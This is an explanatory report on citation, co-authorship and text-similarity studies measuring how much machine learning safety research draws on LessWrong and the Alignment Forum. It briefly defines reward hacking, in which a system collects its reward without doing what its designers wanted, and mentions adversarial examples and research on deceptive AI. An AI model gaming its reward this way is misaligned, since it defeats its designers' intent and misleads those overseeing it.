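# Citation and co-authorship studies of AI safety: how far machine learning research draws on the alignment forums

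## The forums, the research literature and the ways of measuring links between them

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. AI alignment, one part of it, deals with making these systems act in accordance with human values. Much of the early writing on alignment appeared on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, rather than in journals or at conferences. Machine learning researchers now publish on alignment through their field's usual journals and conferences, and a few quantitative studies offer evidence on how far their papers draw on the older forum writing. Their methods are counting citations, mapping which papers cite one another, comparing texts and tracing who writes papers with whom.

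### Two forums and their ties to effective altruism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009. He had written since 2006 for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about reasoning with fewer biases, and his essays from those years, known as the Sequences, became the new site's first material. LessWrong's stated subject is human rationality, but according to a footnote in its guide for new users, Yudkowsky also hoped from the start that better reasoning would help people think about AI.

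Activity on LessWrong declined through 2015 and 2016, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took over the forum and relaunched it on new software. The team has called itself Lightcone Infrastructure since 2021.

Anyone can register on LessWrong, but moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment and reject those they find too weak. They set a higher bar for newcomers who write about AI. Readers then sort the accepted posts and comments by voting, and votes from users who have received many upvotes count for more.

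The Alignment Forum is much narrower. The LessWrong team opened it on 29 October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Anyone can read it, but only members can post without review. In the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a Q&A page with text from 2021, the team estimated that there were 50 to 100 members and warned that professional work on alignment is not enough to qualify. Members came from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, so some were also well placed to write conference papers. When a user complained about the selection in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator answered that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people.

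Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the text to the Alignment Forum. Since August 2021, they can also submit it to the Alignment Forum for review. The two sites share one database and a promoted post appears on both, so researchers counting citations could mistake its two web addresses for two sources.

As a rule of thumb, the Alignment Forum's team accepts any thought that a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. Subjects range from mathematical models of agency to the field's strategic situation. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding AI alignment research* that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work as preprints, and that posts usually had a single author or a very small team. The forum's founders chose this format over a journal because they wanted immediate publication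 and easy linking, and they expected readers' votes to serve as peer review.

Both forums have long had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members rank AI near the top. According to the EA Forum (the movement's discussion site), by July 2022 LessWrong and Lightcone had received $2 million from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, and $760,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to the movement. A further $2.3 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker concerned with risks to humanity's future.

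The financial tie has since weakened. The Future Fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that it no longer received grants from Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. The EA Infrastructure Fund still contributed that year, but Lightcone said it depended mainly on private donors.

### Conferences, peer review and preprints

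Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Three of the most prominent are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Authors submit a complete paper, other researchers review it without pay, and more senior researchers, called area chairs, weigh the reviews. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions that year, up from 9,467 in 2020.

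NeurIPS set a submission deadline of 6 May for its 2026 meeting and scheduled decisions for 24 September, about twenty weeks later. An Alignment Forum member can publish a post the day they finish it.

ICLR runs its reviewing on a website called OpenReview, which makes the conference convenient to study. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) took ICLR records for 2017 to 2024 from OpenReview and used the decision in each record to filter out rejected papers. Researchers with a different question could include them.

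Most machine learning researchers post their papers on the open server arXiv as preprints, before they have passed peer review. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, remarked in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference. Some preprints later become conference papers, but others never do. A preprint therefore falls between a forum post and a reviewed paper. It looks like a paper and has a reference list, but no reviewer has had to approve it.

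### The dispute over where academic AI safety comes from

Some writers trace academic AI safety to the forums and the money around them. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They called ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of existential risk "foundational" to the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They say a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophical worries into five technical problems that machine learning researchers could work on, including reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward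 without doing what its designers wanted.

Transformer, an online publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes the outcome as a "parallel universe for knowledge creation" with its own training programmes, forums and donors.

Lightcone made a stronger claim than any of them, writing in its fundraising appeal that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Lightcone was seeking donations, and its claim concerns executives, who may not write papers. It also cited a 2023 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked about 350 people what had mattered most to their path into work on global catastrophic risks. About 45 named Yudkowsky's writing among their top influences and about 40 named the rest of LessWrong, compared with 125 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy had invited people whose work it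 thought promising, so the respondents were people it already knew of. Even if the figures are accurate, they show how people entered the field and don't establish what their papers draw on.

Other researchers think AI safety has roots independent of the forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and concluded that AI safety extends much older practices of safety engineering, such as those used in aviation and medicine. They searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers on AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed up references from 11 influential papers. The largest group of papers they found dealt with noise and outliers in data. Research on noisy labels probably has little need of LessWrong, so the review shows that a lot of research described as safety has other origins.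 It can't show whether the same is true of research on topics such as deceptive AI systems, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left both forums out of their search, as they acknowledge.

The fear of losing control over machines is also older than the forums. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a coming "dominance of the machine".

The field may have outgrown the forums, even if they came first. The best figures for this view come from *Whose Safety?* (2026). Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, gave the Alignment Forum's predecessor its name. It fell from 17.6% of the safety papers counted for 2020 to 0.6% of those for 2025. Over the same years, the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Such a steep fall in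 agent foundations surely reflects a real change in what researchers publish. But a subject's share can shrink simply because other subjects grow, and a paper on defending a chatbot may still take its view of the danger from a forum post.

The two sides disagree about intellectual dependence. A piece of research depends on an earlier source if it would not exist, or would differ in substance, without that source. This dependence can pass through intermediaries, so an author may depend on a post without having read it.

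### Five measures on five documents

Dependence in this sense is hard to observe, so the studies measure five basic kinds of link that are easier to see. A small invented example shows how these measures work and how much their results can differ.

In this example, Ana writes post A on LessWrong, and Ben writes post B on the Alignment Forum. Chen and Dora release a preprint, P, that cites both posts. Ana and Emil then publish a conference paper, X, and Farah publishes another, Y. Both papers cite the preprint, and neither cites a post. The five documents contain no other references, and nobody else cites them.

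**Direct citation** links two documents if one cites the other. If P cites A and B, and X and Y cite P, there are four links.

**Co-citation** links two documents when a third cites them both. *Co‐citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973) defined it as how often two documents are cited together. Here the preprint cites A and B, so their co-citation count is one, and every other pair has a count of zero.

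**Bibliographic coupling** counts the references that two documents share. Kessler (1963), in *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, grouped a large number of papers this way by machine and found that the groups made sense. In the example, X and Y share one reference, the preprint, and no other pair shares any.

Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019), in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, write the three measures compactly. Let c(i, j) be 1 if document i cites document j, and 0 if it does not. Then, for any pair i and j:

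- direct citation = the larger of c(i, j) and c(j, i)
- bibliographic coupling = the sum, over all documents k, of c(i, k) × c(j, k)
- co-citation = the sum, over all documents k, of c(k, i) × c(k, j)

The preprint is the only work that both X and Y cite, so the sum in the coupling formula is 1.

**Co-authorship** links two researchers if they have written a paper together. Here it links Chen with Dora and Ana with Emil. The posts and Farah's paper have one author each, so they add no links. To connect the papers to the forums, an analyst has to notice that Ana, who co-wrote paper X, also wrote post A.

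**Text similarity** ignores references and authors altogether and compares words. Suppose that post B contains the word "deception" three times and "oversight" four times, and that paper Y has the same two words with the numbers reversed. A common score, the cosine, multiplies the counts word by word, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists of counts (the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5, for each):

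(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

For word counts, the scale runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). If paper X contains "oversight" three times and "robustness" four times, it scores 0.48 (12/25) against post B and 0.36 (9/25) against paper Y. If post A and the preprint share no words with each other or with the other texts, they score 0 against everything. Newer studies replace the word counts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text so that similar texts get similar lists, but the comparison works in much the same way.

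| Measure | Links in the example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | P with A, B, X and Y | From the citing to the cited document |
| Co-citation | A with B | None |
| Bibliographic coupling | X with Y | None |
| Co-authorship | Chen with Dora, Ana with Emil | None |
| Text similarity, cut-off at 0.5 | B with Y | None |

Whether the two conference papers are linked to the forums depends on the measure. Neither is linked by direct citation. By co-authorship, X is linked through Ana, but Y is not. By text similarity, only Y is linked at a cut-off of 0.5, but lowering the cut-off to 0.45 links X as well. Following the references two steps back, through the preprint, links both papers to both posts.

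Only direct citation has a direction, and the formula that Waltman and colleagues use to group papers discards it by taking the larger of the two values for each pair. A map of research clusters made this way can show that two groups of documents belong together but not which drew on the other, although the underlying citation data would show that. Bibliographic coupling, which links documents that share references, is symmetric by construction, as *On Fractional Approach to Analysis of Linked Networks* (2019) sets out. Co-citation, which links documents that are cited together, is also symmetric. Dates can suggest a direction, but a paper's author may never have seen an earlier forum post, and both writers may have picked up their vocabulary from somewhere else.

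The number of references two papers share is fixed once both are published, but their co-citation count can keep changing as new papers come out. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) takes this contrast from Small. A paper that nobody has cited yet has no co-citations, so co-citation analysis leaves out the newest work, as *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) notes. This is a serious loss when studying AI safety, because the field has changed so much since 2020.

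The choice of corpus, the set of documents that a study analyses, can matter more than the choice of measure. In the formulas above, k runs over exactly the documents in the database. A database restricted to peer-reviewed work would leave out the preprint in the example, and every citation link would disappear, including the coupling between the two peer-reviewed papers that remain. Adding a book that post B and paper X both cite would give the two a coupling that they did not have before.

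Specialists have not agreed on which measure is best. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) favors direct citation because bibliographic coupling and co-citation are indirect, though it acknowledges that direct citation leaves some publications without a proper place in any cluster. Klavans and Boyack also favored direct citation in 2017, when they judged clusters against the reference lists of papers with unusually many references. Waltman and colleagues then judged clusters by text similarity, using papers from cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics, and found that bibliographic coupling performed better than direct citation and co-citation. The ranking therefore seems to depend on how the clusters are judged, and none of those three fields has anything comparable to LessWrong.

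One of their points still applies to AI safety. Two citation measures tend to be wrong in the same cases, for instance when an author cites one source where another would have been more relevant, while text similarity is wrong for other reasons. If a citation map and a text comparison both show forum posts close to conference papers, that is better evidence of a connection than two citation maps that match.

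## Counts of citations to forum posts in research papers

The simplest way to check whether machine learning papers draw on the forums is to look for LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts in their reference lists. Nobody appears to have published the share of peer-reviewed machine learning papers that cite such posts, either for the whole field or for its safety papers alone.

There is no citation rate to support either the belief that academic safety research grew out of LessWrong or the belief that researchers ignore the forums.

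### One database and one reference list

The closest thing to a count is a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, which is AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two people compiled it in 2020 as a side project, partly to help donors judge research organisations. They tried to include nearly all the papers, books and reports produced from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that worked at least partly on safety, about 360 items. About 570 more items came from earlier years, other organisations and less traditional formats, including forum posts.

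The compilers included posts only if they seemed notable, and considered their coverage of posts too haphazard to analyse. Their count of technical safety works fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 when web content was excluded, but rose from 125 to 161 when it was included.

They also recorded citation counts where they could, mostly by scraping Google Scholar. These counts can't show the rate at which research papers cite forum posts. Google Scholar counts citations from theses and think-tank reports as well as ICML papers, and the database doesn't identify the citing works. The more basic problem is that the database starts from works that might be cited, while a rate has to be calculated from a set of papers that might cite them, including papers that cite no posts.

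*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, cites a 2022 Alignment Forum post about outer and inner misalignment (whether the fault lies in the goal that developers set or in the goal that the system learned). Roytburg and Miller were studying research communities, so they had more reason than most to cite a forum, and one case does not show how common the practice is. The reference list gives "Alignment Forum" as the author instead of the person who wrote the post, so a search for that person's name would miss the citation.

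### How often papers cite tweets and university blogs

Analysts have counted citations to other informal web sources. *Which papers cited which tweets?* (2020) used Scopus, which lets users search the text of references. A search for Twitter's address followed by the word "status" found 2,910 publications from 2007 to 2019, and a closer check of their references removed one that cited no tweet. More than 35 million papers appeared in those years, so at most about one in 12,000 cited a tweet. The practice was growing fast, though, with more than half of the citing papers dating from 2018 and 2019.

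The London School of Economics (LSE) blogs are a closer parallel. Academics use them to summarise research and comment on current events, and editors select and revise the posts. In *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, Arrebola (2017) also used Scopus and found more than 800 journal articles and books that cited an LSE blog post. The most cited blog, on the impact of research, accounted for more than 200 citations.

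Arrebola gave a count but no denominator, which can be roughly estimated from the tweet study. That study covered 35 million papers over 13 years, or about 2.7 million a year. At that pace, somewhat over 17 million papers appeared between the start of 2011 and Arrebola's search in June 2017, so the LSE rate would be near 0.005%, or roughly one paper in 20,000.

This doesn't mean that academics ignore the LSE's blogs, because more than 80% of the citing works came from the social sciences, while the 17 million include all of chemistry and medicine. A forum citation rate would depend just as much on the denominator. Forum citations would almost certainly look negligible as a fraction of everything in Scopus, even if a large share of papers on deceptive AI systems contained one. The LSE and Twitter figures therefore don't indicate how many safety papers cite the forums.

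Arrebola's interviews are more useful here than the count. The interviewees had each cited LSE blogs several times, yet several called themselves only "sporadic readers", and most had found the posts through Twitter or word of mouth. Citing a forum post likewise wouldn't show that a researcher belongs to the forum's community. But LSE academics cited the blogs more than academics at any other institution did, and one of them cited his own posts, which he had written as "glorified footnotes" to his published studies. Another interviewee cited a post because the journal version of the research was taking too long to appear.

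Some citations don't reflect influence. The paper that cited the most tweets (55) studied how Donald Trump used Twitter. A study of LessWrong's users could similarly add dozens of forum citations to a count without building on any ideas in the posts.

### Why citation databases miss forum posts

The Scopus searches worked because Scopus keeps the text of references and lets users search it for a web address. Free citation databases are more convenient for large studies, but they mainly store links between records, so they can't link a citation to a post that has no record.

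OpenAlex is an open catalogue of more than 320 million scholarly works. It takes a paper's reference list from a source such as Crossref, an agency that registers permanent identifiers for publications, and can sometimes also extract references from the PDF. It then tries to match each reference to a work already in the catalogue, first by DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles carry. If there is no DOI, it uses other details such as the title, which is less reliable. According to OpenAlex's help page *Citations*, "references to unknown works are dropped".

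OpenAlex grew out of an older Microsoft database and takes new records from Crossref, PubMed, university repositories and similar sources, according to its *Works Overview*. Web forums aren't among the sources listed, and forum posts don't normally have DOIs. A conference paper could therefore print the full address of a LessWrong post in its reference list and still show no forum citation in OpenAlex, so a search there that finds none can't show whether papers cite the forums.

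Semantic Scholar, another free database, draws on a wider range of sources. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) lists more than 50, including preprint servers, publishers and the platform's own web crawler. But it filters references in a similar way. *S2ORC* (2019) describes a corpus of 81.1 million papers drawn from Semantic Scholar, of which 27.6 million had reference lists. The software linked references to papers by title, so it could not link an entry that was only a web address. If a post's author had also released it as a preprint under the same title, the software might well credit a citation of the post to the preprint instead of the forum.

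Some full-text collections of arXiv papers keep the raw text of each reference before trying to match it. These collections are better for finding citations to forum posts, because a search for the forums' web addresses would also find references that are dropped during matching.

Google Scholar has indexed some posts from the EA Forum, LessWrong's sister site, although it asks that a website consist "primarily of scholarly articles", such as journal papers, technical reports and preprints, and a discussion forum hardly meets that description. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *google scholar is now listing some ea forum posts* found about 48 indexed posts, a tiny part of the site, and several users noticed that the titles were wrong. One participant guessed that Google had found the posts because academic articles cited them. If so, anyone using Google Scholar to estimate how often papers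 cite posts would be starting from a biased sample, because papers had already cited the posts in it.

In January 2023 a forum user complained that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had no easy way to cite a post, unlike MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians that generates references. Another user replied that generating references would be simple but not very valuable unless citation indexes also included the posts. A third had got essays from a personal website into Google Scholar by adding hidden labels to each page giving the title, author and date.

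Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs, solves the problem more thoroughly. It gives each post a DOI and collects citations from Crossref every week, so a post can accumulate citations much as a journal article does.

### Why authors may leave forum posts out

Better databases would reveal only the citations that authors chose to make. An author may take an idea from a forum post and cite something else, or nothing.

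Conference rules make it easy to leave forum posts uncited. ICLR's reviewer guide for its 2023 conference encouraged authors to cite all relevant papers, but allowed reviewers to excuse them for not knowing about work that hadn't passed peer review, including papers that had appeared only on arXiv. The guide didn't forbid citing forum posts, but a post is further from peer review than an arXiv preprint, so omitting one is even less likely to count against a submission.

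Authors may also expect a forum citation to look bad. An August 2022 LessWrong post argued that researchers should put their better posts on arXiv, partly because citing a preprint gives a machine learning paper more credibility than citing a forum. It also argued that Google Scholar would index the work, more people would read it, and its visible citations would attract further readers. One commenter added that some researchers don't want to signal an affiliation with a group that outsiders find a bit weird. Another said that when preparing evidence summaries for government and industry, they had almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and publication repositories didn't index.

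A student writing a dissertation on AI and law raised the same worry. The student wanted to cite LessWrong, believed that many alignment ideas had started there without mainstream authors citing them, and asked for help justifying the choice. The most detailed reply was to judge each post by its type, since some resembled working papers and others news reports or textbook chapters. The student may be right about where the ideas started, but a paper's reference list can't confirm origins it doesn't cite.

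A more respectable reason for caution is that web pages change. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) reviews research on "reference rot", in which a cited page disappears or its content changes. In a 2014 study of scientific literature, Klein and colleagues found the problem in a fifth of links to web pages. Two years later, members of the same group reported that more than three quarters of the web references they examined pointed to content that had changed since the citation. Authors can edit a LessWrong post years after publishing it, whereas a preprint server keeps each version.

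Moving a post to arXiv takes more work than the advice suggests. First-time authors may need an endorsement from someone who already publishes there, and moderators can reject a submission. One contributor to the discussion logged 89 hours turning a post into a paper, after spending perhaps 20 hours on the post. A collaborator, who had put in another 20 to 60 hours, said much of the conversion work went into new text, figures and references, and considered these real improvements. An experienced safety researcher suggested as a rule of thumb that work which took less than 300 hours probably doesn't belong on arXiv, which would exclude most posts.

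arXiv twice rejected a well-regarded forum analysis of grokking (when a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data), first as a printout of the web page and then as a typeset paper. Some solid research can therefore be cited only as a forum post.

When a forum post becomes a preprint, later citations mostly go to the preprint. A LessWrong post on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, became an arXiv paper that had collected about 57 citations by 2022. None of those counts as a forum citation, although the paper would probably not exist without the post. The forum citation rate could therefore fall while the forums' ideas spread, because more authors turned their posts into preprints.

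### How to make a sound count

A sound count starts with a list of papers chosen independently of the forums. The accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS would be a natural choice, with separate results for the safety papers among them. Researchers should identify the safety papers by subject, because a search for words popular on LessWrong would favour authors who read it and make the citation rate too high.

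The analyst also has to choose which version of a paper to count, because an author might cite a post in the preprint and delete the reference before submission, or add one later. The final conference version is the right one for questions about peer-reviewed research, but comparing it with the preprint would show whether review leads authors to remove forum citations. That comparison would be one of the few direct tests of the idea that authors avoid citing forum posts.

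The next step is to extract the web addresses, and the share found depends heavily on the method. For *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents*, Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2026) had two people read 200 arXiv papers and record every address, 2,338 different ones in all. They then measured the share that each automatic method recovered. Searching the plain text of the PDF, as many studies do, recovered 24%. GROBID, a widely used program that turns PDFs into structured documents, recovered 29%, and the papers' original LaTeX files yielded 50%.

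Most of the missing addresses weren't visible on the page. A PDF can display a title or the word "link" and keep the address in a separate layer that makes the text clickable. Obadage and colleagues recovered 81% of the addresses by searching that layer along with the visible text, and searching the LaTeX files too raised this to 88%. Line breaks also caused problems, since about 18% of the addresses ran over more than one line.

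These figures may not carry over to forum citations. More than half of the 200 papers were from physics, the oldest dated from 1992, and every paper had at least three web addresses. Searching the text and the clickable layer recovered 99% of links to arXiv but none of those to Amazon's cloud computing service. Nobody has published a recovery rate for links to LessWrong.

Obadage and colleagues accepted an address only if it was completely correct, but a forum count can be less strict. Each post's modern address contains a 17-character code that identifies the post, followed by a version of the title, so it doesn't matter if a line break cuts off the end of the title. The code is the same on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so the analyst can merge the two addresses of a promoted post. Older LessWrong addresses have a different format, and some papers may link to mirror sites or use shortened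 links, so these cases need separate rules.

With the citations in hand, there are two different rates to report. Take an invented set of 1,000 papers with 60 references each, of which 100 papers cite two forum posts each. Then:

- share of papers with a forum citation = 100 / 1,000 = 10%
- share of references that are forum citations = (100 × 2) / (1,000 × 60) = 200 / 60,000 = 0.33%

Both figures are correct, but one sounds substantial and the other trivial, so a writer could choose between them to make the forums look important or unimportant. A good study would report both. One can also change without the other. If 20 papers cited ten posts each, the share of references would still be 0.33%, but the share of papers would drop to 2%. The share of papers is the better measure of how widely authors cite the forums, while the share of references shows how much of what they cite comes from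 them.

Suppose the software finds only 60% of the forum links. It will find about 120 of the 200 citations, and the measured share of references will fall from 0.33% to 0.20%. The effect on the share of papers depends on how the missed links are spread across papers. If each link has an independent 60% chance of detection, the software overlooks a paper only when it misses both of its links, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so it finds 84 of the 100 papers, or 8.4% of the whole set. If it instead finds every link in some papers and none in others, for example because of how their PDFs were made, it finds only 60 papers, or 6%.

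The recovery rates that Obadage and colleagues measured would have the following effect on the same invented papers.

| Extraction method | Addresses recovered | Forum citations found, of 200 | Papers found, of 100, if misses are independent | Papers found, of 100, if whole papers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text of the PDF | 24% | 48 | 42 | 24 |
| GROBID | 29% | 58 | 50 | 29 |
| LaTeX files | 50% | 100 | 75 | 50 |
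| Text and clickable layer | 81% | 162 | 96 | 81 |
| Text, clickable layer and LaTeX files | 88% | 176 | 99 | 88 |

A study using plain text could report that 2.4% of papers cite the forums when the true figure is 10%. Two studies of the same papers could therefore get results that differ by a factor of about four for purely technical reasons.

Checking by hand reduces the problem but takes a lot of work. An analyst can easily remove false hits by looking at every link the software found. During the same check, the analyst can separate citations in reference lists from links in footnotes, which made up about 12% of the addresses in Obadage and colleagues' sample, and mark self-citations and papers that study the forums themselves.

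Missed citations are harder to find because they are in the papers without any hits. In the version of the example where the software finds 84 papers, 16 of the other 916 also cite a post. Someone who read the references of 200 of these 916 papers, picked at random, would expect to find three or four of the 16, but could easily find anywhere from one to seven by chance. When the result is scaled up to all 916 papers, finding one would give a corrected rate of about 9%, and finding seven would give nearly 12%. The estimate is still useful, and far better than the uncorrected figure from a weak method.

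Obadage and colleagues also ran their software on a large random sample of arXiv papers from 1992 to 2024 and released the web addresses it found, with results from several formats for about 360,000 papers. Searching that list for the two forums would give a rough first answer with much less effort. The sample covers every field on arXiv and includes preprints that never passed peer review, so an analyst would have to pick out the machine learning papers and check which of them a conference or journal had accepted.

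## Citation-based maps of AI safety research

Searching reference lists for forum posts tests one kind of link. A citation map uses millions of reference lists to sort papers into research clusters, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand which papers belong together. Papers in a cluster cite one another more than they cite papers outside it. If papers that discuss the forums' worries about AI fell into the same clusters as technical safety papers, the two would plausibly form one literature.

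The main maps of AI safety research come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Its Map of Science covers every field of research and has been online since October 2021. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now maintains it.

### How CSET builds the map

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, describe the original method. They merged three widely used citation databases (Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph) with a large Chinese-language one, the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure. After removing duplicates they had 237.6 million documents. More than half of these had no usable citation links, so the team dropped them and built the clusters as follows:

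1. They selected the 54.7 million articles that had at least one reference and at least one citation in the data, and joined them by direct citation.
2. They ran the Leiden algorithm, which searches for a grouping with high modularity. Modularity is high when groups contain many more links than a random grouping would.
3. They dissolved every group with fewer than 50 articles, which left 126,915 clusters.
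4. They added the remaining articles to the clusters with which they shared the most links.

The finished map held 104.9 million articles, or about 830 per cluster, so a subject as broad as AI safety would be spread over many clusters. Citations between clusters are normal, and two separate clusters can cite each other heavily. In test runs, only about 24% of the references in a typical review article were to papers in the review's own cluster.

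To place the clusters on the map, Rahkovsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each was connected to the others:

strength of A's connection to B = links between A and B / all links between A and other clusters

Suppose a small cluster has 1,000 outside links, a large one has 20,000, and 200 links join the two. The connection's strength is 20% for the small cluster and 1% for the large one. The difference comes only from their size, because the formula doesn't account for who cites whom. The team kept only each cluster's 20 strongest connections, so the large cluster in this example might keep no connection to the small one. A layout program drew strongly connected clusters close together.

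Distances on ETO's map are approximate. Its *Documentation* explains that an exact picture would need thousands of dimensions, one for each cluster.

### What happens to citations of forum posts

CSET estimated in 2021 that its merged data held roughly 90% of the world's scientific literature. The sources did not include LessWrong or the Alignment Forum then, and the current ones (The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex) don't either. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus, an "article" is a work from a journal, preprint server or similar venue, and the citation data link articles only to other articles in the sources. A forum post and all citations to it are therefore missing from the map unless one of the databases has a record for the post.

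In the earlier invented example, a preprint cites two forum posts, and two conference papers cite the preprint. CSET's map would omit the posts, so it would not show that the preprint drew on the forums. The other three documents would stay linked and might well share a cluster.

The missing posts also affect where the map places papers. A paper that cites 20 forum posts and ten robotics papers would probably be grouped with the robotics papers, because the algorithm would use only those ten references. The map therefore makes research that draws on the forums look more conventionally academic than it is. It can provide only indirect evidence of the forums' influence, by showing whether technical safety papers are grouped with published works that share the forums' concerns, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

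### Eight clusters of safety research in 2022

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) was the first detailed attempt to find AI safety on the map. It used the version of the map that existed before August 2021, so its results describe the field before chatbots based on large language models became popular.

They looked for three kinds of technical work. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in some circumstances, interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of models understandable, and reward learning has a system infer its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one. The search had four steps:

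1. Toner and Acharya took keywords from three overviews of AI safety: a blog post by DeepMind, a list of research topics from Open Philanthropy, and a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They left out terms that were too common in machine learning, such as "distributional shift".
2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers. There were 42.
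3. They read 20 to 30 recent titles from each cluster and removed those that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction or health records. This left 13.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster, and dropped clusters in which less than 40% of papers seemed relevant. Eight survived, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share of the 15,197 | Most-cited works |
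|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 40% | "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2014), "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015) |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 33% | "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2014) |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 27% | "A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration" (2009), two papers on inverse reinforcement learning (2004 and 2000) |

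One cluster of 4,406 papers dominated robustness research. Almost all of it concerned adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a system fail. The two most-cited robustness papers helped introduce the idea, for instance with a picture of a school bus that a classifier confidently labelled an ostrich. The most-cited interpretability paper, which offered a way to see what happens inside networks that classify images, had more than twice as many citations as the next.

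The reward-learning papers were older and came largely from robotics. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers what reward could explain the behaviour it observes. Both highly cited papers on this method appeared before LessWrong existed. Toner and Acharya found reward learning an awkward fit for the label "AI safety". They knew of some researchers who worked on it because goals are hard to specify, but much of the work in these clusters seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

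The relevance figures for two reward-learning clusters differ between the main text and the appendix. For a cluster of 1,352 papers, the figure is 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix, and for one of 435 papers, it is 62% and 59%. Toner and Acharya state a margin of about ten percentage points, which could explain the second difference but not the first. The differences don't affect which clusters were selected, since even the lower figures are well above the 40% cut-off. The estimated total of relevant papers in all eight clusters would be about 12,700 with the main text's figures and 12,400 with the appendix's.

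Toner and Acharya compared their eight clusters with nearly 2,000 clusters made up mostly of AI papers, which held over 1.9 million papers, and concluded that safety research might be less than 1% of AI research. The papers in the eight clusters amount to 0.8% of that total, or a little under 0.7% after removing those that seemed irrelevant. Both figures leave out safety papers in other clusters, as Toner and Acharya acknowledge, so their estimate is best read as the share of AI research in clusters devoted to these three subjects.

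### Cluster #54141

Toner and Acharya also came across a ninth cluster, #54141. It held 1,268 papers on AI risk, AGI, superintelligence, the philosophy of intelligence, futurism and public opinion, along with a little technical safety research. They judged about 41% of it relevant to AI safety. They required at least half of a cluster's papers to be AI papers, and this one fell short, so they described it in an appendix.

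Its most-cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near* (2005), a popular book that predicted machines would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was second, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec. "Concrete Problems" was on the philosophers' side of the map, which is odd because Roytburg and Miller treat it as the bridge from philosophical worries to technical research.

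The simplest explanation is that technical safety research had separate origins. The most-cited works support this, at least for robustness and reward learning. Research on adversarial examples began with a surprising discovery about image classifiers, and inverse reinforcement learning was already an established method when DeepMind and Open Philanthropy included such work in their accounts of safety. Much of the research in the eight clusters seems to have started for other reasons and been labeled "AI safety" later.

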